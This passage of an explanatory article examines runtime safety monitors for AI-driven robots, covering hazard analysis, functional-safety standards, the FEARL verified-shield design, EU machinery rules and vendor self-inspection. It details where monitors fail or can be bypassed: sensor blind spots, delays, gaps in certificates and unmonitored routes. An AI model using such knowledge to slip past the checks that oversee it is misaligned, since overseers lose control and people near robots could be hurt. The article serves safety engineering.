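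Some robots can wait for review as easily as the email can. In December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove about 400 metres on Mars along a route planned by an AI model, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. A signal takes about 20 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth could have approved each movement as it happened. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables, according to NASA. A mistake could have left the rover stuck for good, but the commands could wait for these checks because the terrain wasn't going to change in the meantime.

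A slow robot arm in a closed cell is similar. If a locked gate keeps people out, a critic can spend a minute reviewing each step, although the arm may still break whatever it is holding.

| Task | Does the scene stay the same during review? | Can someone undo a mistake? | Is it harmless to wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a draft contract | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Sending an email | Usually | No | Usually |
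| Routing network traffic | No | Often, by sending the data again | No |
| Driving a rover on Mars | Almost entirely | Perhaps not | Yes |
| Moving a slow arm in a closed cell | Yes | Sometimes | Usually |
| Crossing a warehouse aisle | No | Not after a collision | Only outside the aisle |

The most important property is whether an approval will still be correct when the action happens. A slow and careful critic can protect even an irreversible action if its approval will stay correct until then and it can get the facts it needs. The robot needs a fast monitor with current sensor readings if the approval will be out of date by then, because better judgement can't make up for the delay. Reversibility then determines how thorough the review has to be, and the harm from waiting determines where the robot may stop for it.

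Engineers can change some of these properties. If a barrier keeps forklifts and people out of the aisle until the robot has crossed, the scene stays the same and a critic has more time to check the action. The forklifts then have to wait, so this makes sense when a robot rarely crosses and carries a dangerous load, but not when robots cross every minute.

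## What must be shown before a monitor is trusted

A monitor protects people only if six claims about it are all true. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence an engineer can collect | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The rules cover the hazards | A hazard analysis and accident records | Hazards missing from both |
| The monitor implements the rules | A formal proof, code review and tests | Whether the rules are right |
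| The sensors report truly | Trials with people, glass, dust and poor light | Conditions outside the trials |
| The monitor acts in time | Delays measured under full load | Rare delays, and floors or loads that lengthen braking |
| The fallback works | Many stops on the real robot, some with injected faults | Combinations of load, floor and posture that the testers skipped |
| Nothing bypasses the monitor | Wiring plans, and attempts to move the robot with the monitor off | Routes that a later update opens |

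If an engineer is 99% sure of each of six claims, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 6%. A perfect proof of one of them, that the monitor implements its rules, would lower this only to 5%. Zheng and colleagues argue that a proved property of a model is useful in practice only if engineers connect it to a requirement of the whole system.

For the first claim, engineers have systematic methods of looking for hazards. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) applies one called STPA to a warehouse robot with a top speed of 2 m/s. Analysts using STPA take each command and ask when giving it, withholding it or mistiming it would be dangerous. Negri, who heads robotics safety at Amazon Robotics, lists nine dangerous cases. In one, the robot drives off while someone is still 0.8 metres away, because its AI's confidence has risen again.

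In several of Negri's scenarios, every part works as designed. In one, a passing robot blocks the laser scanner for 67 milliseconds, and a person walks into the blind spot. In another, software designed for 20 robots serves 50, and its delay grows from 22 to 180 milliseconds. A robot at full speed travels another 32 cm in the added time. The method is good at finding such interactions, but it can't show that it has found them all.

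Timing requirements also need careful reading. Negri's draft requires a stop command within 100 milliseconds in 95% of cases, and always within 150. But this time is measured from when the software detects the person, so a one-second delay in detection doesn't count against the target. Another requirement allows the robot 2 seconds to slow to 0.5 m/s after its monitor detects unfamiliar input or a failing sensor. A robot slowing steadily from full speed would cover 2.5 metres in that time.

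The draft allows the fallback to create a new hazard in just under 2% of interventions. At the 29 false stops per shift in the earlier warehouse example, that could mean a new hazard about every two shifts.

### What ISO 13849 and IEC 61508 ask

Under ISO 13849, the designer first works out how reliable a protective function must be, based on how severe the injury could be, how often people come near the hazard, and whether they could get out of the way. The designer must then show that the hardware reaches the required performance level. That calculation uses the number of parallel channels, how long the parts last before a dangerous fault, the share of such faults that self-tests detect, and the protection against failures in which a single cause disables several channels.

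IEC 61508 requires similar calculations and covers the function's whole life, from the hazard analysis until the machine is scrapped. Neither standard uses a calculated failure rate for software mistakes. Both require working methods meant to prevent them, including written specifications, reviews and tests, and the requirements get stricter at higher levels.

For functions in frequent or continuous use, SIL 2 and performance level d (the rating of Digit's safety PLC) both cover rates of at least 10⁻⁷ but less than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it would prevent the stop from working when the robot needed it. Fifty warehouse robots that each work 2,000 hours a year accumulate 100,000 hours annually, so the fleet could expect one dangerous failure every 10 to 100 years. Such a failure would injure someone only if a person were also in the robot's way.

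Nobody can demonstrate such a rate just by running the robots. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the fleet would have to run for about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, which would take 30 years. Negri's largest planned trial has 120 robots running for six months. Even if they ran around the clock without a dangerous failure, the true rate could still be almost six times the limit for level d. Engineers normally calculate the rate instead, from the known failure rates of relays, chips and other parts.

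### Why a person detector fits badly

That calculation doesn't work for a neural network that detects people, because the network can miss someone even when no part has failed. In one of Negri's scenarios, the workers wear yellow vests that were absent from the training data. The network detects nobody, even though the processor is working, the self-tests pass and the camera image is sharp.

A network's failure rate also depends on where it is used. In another scenario, new lighting lowers the detector's accuracy from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months without setting off any alarm. Negri argues that the classical standards assume that behaviour is fully specified, that engineers can list the possible faults, and that validation happens once. None of these assumptions holds for learned systems in a large fleet.

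The gap is also numerically large. Negri's target is for the AI perception to detect at least 98% of hazards across 50,000 test scenarios, which allows 1,000 misses. Suppose a robot meets someone in its path once an hour and the detector is its only protection. A 2% miss rate would then mean one miss every 50 hours, a rate 20,000 times the limit for level d. This comparison is harsher than the real design warrants, since test scenarios may be harder than an ordinary hour and the robot also has a simple proximity check. But it shows why a good detection score can't stand in for a performance level.

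A simple laser scanner fits the standards much better than a neural network does, because it applies a distance rule and its faults are mostly component failures. One sensible arrangement, similar to the example of the hot pan and the child, is for the scanner to trigger the rated stop and for the neural network to be allowed only to slow the robot or widen a zone.

### The robot standard and the AI standard

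In 2025, ISO published new editions of ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the application and the cell around it. The 2011 editions usually required safety functions to meet performance level d, with a structure that tolerates any single fault. The new editions give more specific requirements for each function and include earlier guidance on people and robots sharing a space. They still express reliability as performance levels or SILs, so the difficulty with learned detectors remains. A separate standard for legged robots, ISO 25785-1, is not yet published.

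ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* was published in January 2024 as technical report TR 5469. A technical report offers guidance but imposes no requirements, as the certification company Nemko Digital explains. Its successor, TS 22440, is supposed to add them. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* says Part 1 of TS 22440 covers three situations: AI inside a safety function, a safety function without AI that guards an AI system, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. A network that detects people and stops the robot falls under the first. A laser scanner guarding a robot driven by a VLA falls under the second, which is much easier to assess with existing methods.

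Negri expected TS 22440 to be published in 2026. The comment period closed on 11 April 2026 for the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain worked examples. The draft can still change before publication, so a manufacturer who designs to it now may have to revise the design.

### FEARL: proving the last step

Another approach is to make the part that needs a proof small enough to prove. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, do this with a design called FEARL, which works as follows:

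1. A large model reads the camera image and the instruction and condenses them into a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1.
2. A small network, with two layers of 32 units, receives this list together with readings from dedicated safety sensors, such as 11 laser distances. It chooses the robot's action.
3. Before deployment, a verification program searches the small network's possible inputs for regions in which it never chooses a forbidden action.
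4. While the robot works, actions chosen in those certified regions go straight through. Everywhere else, a shield checks the action and replaces it if a rule forbids it.

A typical rule is "if the three front distances are all 20 cm or less, don't drive forward". The certificate has to hold for every list of numbers the large model could send, so the numbers need a fixed range. If the large model misreads the instruction, it can still send the robot to the wrong room, but it can't make the small network break a rule in a region where the certificate is correct.

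Corsi and colleagues tested FEARL in three simulated settings, one of them with two different large models. Verification took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes.

| Simulated task | Inputs certified | Success without / with shield | Rule violations without / with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a dot in a square | 99.4% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Indoor robot, custom model | 78.9% | 73.1% / 71.3% | 1.3% / 0% |
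| Indoor robot, VLA | 91.2% | 80.1% / 68.2% | 2.7% / 0% |
| Outdoor four-legged robot | 82.7% | 89.6% / 87.2% | 1.6% / 0% |

The shield replaced only 1.1% of the VLA-based robot's actions, but the robot's success rate fell by 12 percentage points. Evidently, even a few interventions can cause many runs to fail.

On a real wheeled robot, FEARL had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield. Without the shield, the robot collided in 27.8% of runs. It reached its goal in 61.1% of runs either way. In one failed run, the position tracker gave a wrong location, but the robot kept avoiding obstacles because the small network relies on the laser for that. This is useful evidence for separate safety sensors. However, zero collisions in 18 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 15%.

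### What FEARL's proof covers and omits

The proof covers only the small network's choices, and only statistically. In the simulations, the verifier's target is 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified volume is wrong. The robot may visit some inputs far more often than others, so the share of time it spends in the wrongly certified volume may differ from that volume's share of the total. The paper's bound on violations therefore multiplies the 0.5% by the certified share and by a factor for uneven visits, which is never less than 1. For the indoor robot with the custom model, the bound is at least 0.39% of decisions, or about 57 violations an hour at four decisions a second.

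The certificate allows 57 violations an hour. The simulated robot had far fewer, so the bound is loose, but it can't support a claim of less than one dangerous failure per million hours. With five rules and three possible actions, a short program could check every action directly and close this gap. Corsi and colleagues want to avoid constant checking because it can become slow for robots with continuous commands and many rules.

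Going through the other claims for the indoor robot turns up more gaps:

- **Rules.** The 11 laser distances are 18 degrees apart. As written, no rule applies if only the middle one is short, so a thin pole straight ahead at 20 cm isn't covered.
- **Sensors.** If the laser gets no valid return in some direction, the real robot's software enters the maximum distance, 3 metres. A glass door that returns no light would therefore count as open floor.
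- **Timing.** The software averages three to five scans, taken about ten times a second. If someone steps into a clear path, the average can take up to half a second to fall to the true distance. The simulated robot moves at 0.25 m/s and would cover 12.5 cm in that time, but the warehouse robot would cover a metre.
- **Fallback.** The robot can turn left, turn right or drive forward. With obstacles within 20 cm on both sides, the rules forbid all three, and "stop" isn't on the list.

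None of these gaps contradicts the proof, because the proof is about what the network does with the numbers it receives. Most would be easy to fix. For example, treating a missing return as an obstacle would protect the robot from the glass door but cause more false stops.

Hazards that depend on what the objects are can be harder for a monitor to prevent. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that FEARL can't enforce a rule such as keeping a glass cup away from the edge of a table.

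### The EU Machinery Regulation

European Union law will soon require third-party assessment of some learned monitors. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, counts software as a safety component if it fulfils a safety function and reaches the market separately. The summary in the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that need third-party assessment. One is safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. Another is machinery with such systems built in.

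Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) and a Northern Ireland Assembly document both give that date.

It is less clear what "self-evolving" means. Most person detectors learn during development and stay fixed after the sale. In a blog post, Cristal Standards (2025) favours a broad reading, under which the rules apply whether a system learned its behaviour in training or keeps learning at work. On a narrow reading, only a system that keeps learning would count. The consultancy IBF Solutions quotes a passage that fits the narrow reading better, in which manufacturers are asked to consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour. The broad reading makes more sense for safety, because a fixed network can overlook a worker in a yellow vest as easily as one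 that keeps learning can.

In July 2026, the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the AI Act into the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission still has to write them, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Assessors may therefore have to judge learned safety components without them for up to 18 months. EUROGIP notes that the Machinery Regulation's general health and safety requirements apply in full in the meantime, and that manufacturers can rely on standards adopted under the AI Act once those are available.

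### The Figure AI lawsuit

Much of the evidence for a monitor comes from the company that wants to sell the robot, and that company may not welcome a safety engineer's findings. Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure, which makes the Helix 02 system, sued the company over his firing after he raised safety risks. He filed the complaint in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

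Gruendel alleges that Figure fired him in September 2025 after he warned executives that its robots could seriously injure people. According to Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, Gruendel says he told them the robots could fracture a human skull and that one had cut a quarter-inch gash into a steel refrigerator door during a malfunction. He also alleges that the company "gutted" a safety plan he had presented to two prospective investors, the same month it closed a large funding round. Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance, that his allegations are false, and that it will discredit them in court.

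These reports cover the filing and the company's reply, but no ruling. It is unclear how far the case has moved since, so the claims remain allegations.

A company that tests its own monitor has a conflict of interest. An engineer who finds that the monitor fails to detect people may delay a launch or a funding round for the company that pays their salary. An outside assessor can reduce this pressure only if they see the failed tests as well as the successful ones. Registering the test plan and the pass mark with the assessor before testing begins makes it harder for the company to leave out a bad result later.

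### May a vendor inspect its own platform?

The case for letting NVIDIA's lab inspect robots built on NVIDIA's own Halos platform rests on accreditation and outside certifiers. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) argues in *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026) that the accreditation independently verifies the lab's competence, consistency and impartiality. ANAB, which granted the accreditation, is ANSI's own accreditation board.

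Controls, Drives & Automation's *Full-stack safety system for physical AI* (2026) reports that six certification companies, including TÜV Rheinland and UL Solutions, recognise NVIDIA's inspection lab as part of their process. NVIDIA describes the lab's reports as supporting evidence for the certifier's final approval. Because NVIDIA knows its own hardware best, its inspectors may also notice a misused function that an outsider would overlook.

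The lab's accreditation confirms that it has safeguards against bias, but not that it is independent of NVIDIA. ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025) classifies the lab as a "Type C (second party) body". Under the standard for inspection bodies, a Type A body must be independent of the companies that make and supply what it inspects. A Type C body may belong to such a company, as long as the people who inspect a product are not the ones who make or supply it.

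According to the June 2025 version of the lab's scope, its inspectors review documents for robots to check conformity with NVIDIA's own requirements for its IGX computers, which are based on IEC 61508 and ISO 13849. For cars, the scope also lists ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a person detector that has no fault but still misses someone. The IGX entries list no equivalent standard, although a general entry covers AI safety and refers to TR 5469.

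Such a lab is well placed to check whether a robot maker has followed the manual, but not to judge whether the manual is right. Outside bodies do examine the platform itself. In June 2026, TÜV Rheinland was inspecting IGX Thor and the Halos software to see whether they were ready for functional safety certification. Outside certifiers have conflicts of their own, since manufacturers usually pay them, but they don't profit from selling the platform.

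The arrangement is acceptable if the final certifier tests the platform's assumptions instead of relying on the lab's certificate. For a person detector, that means testing it in the customer's building, with people the developers didn't choose, and publishing how often it misses people and how often it stops the robot unnecessarily.
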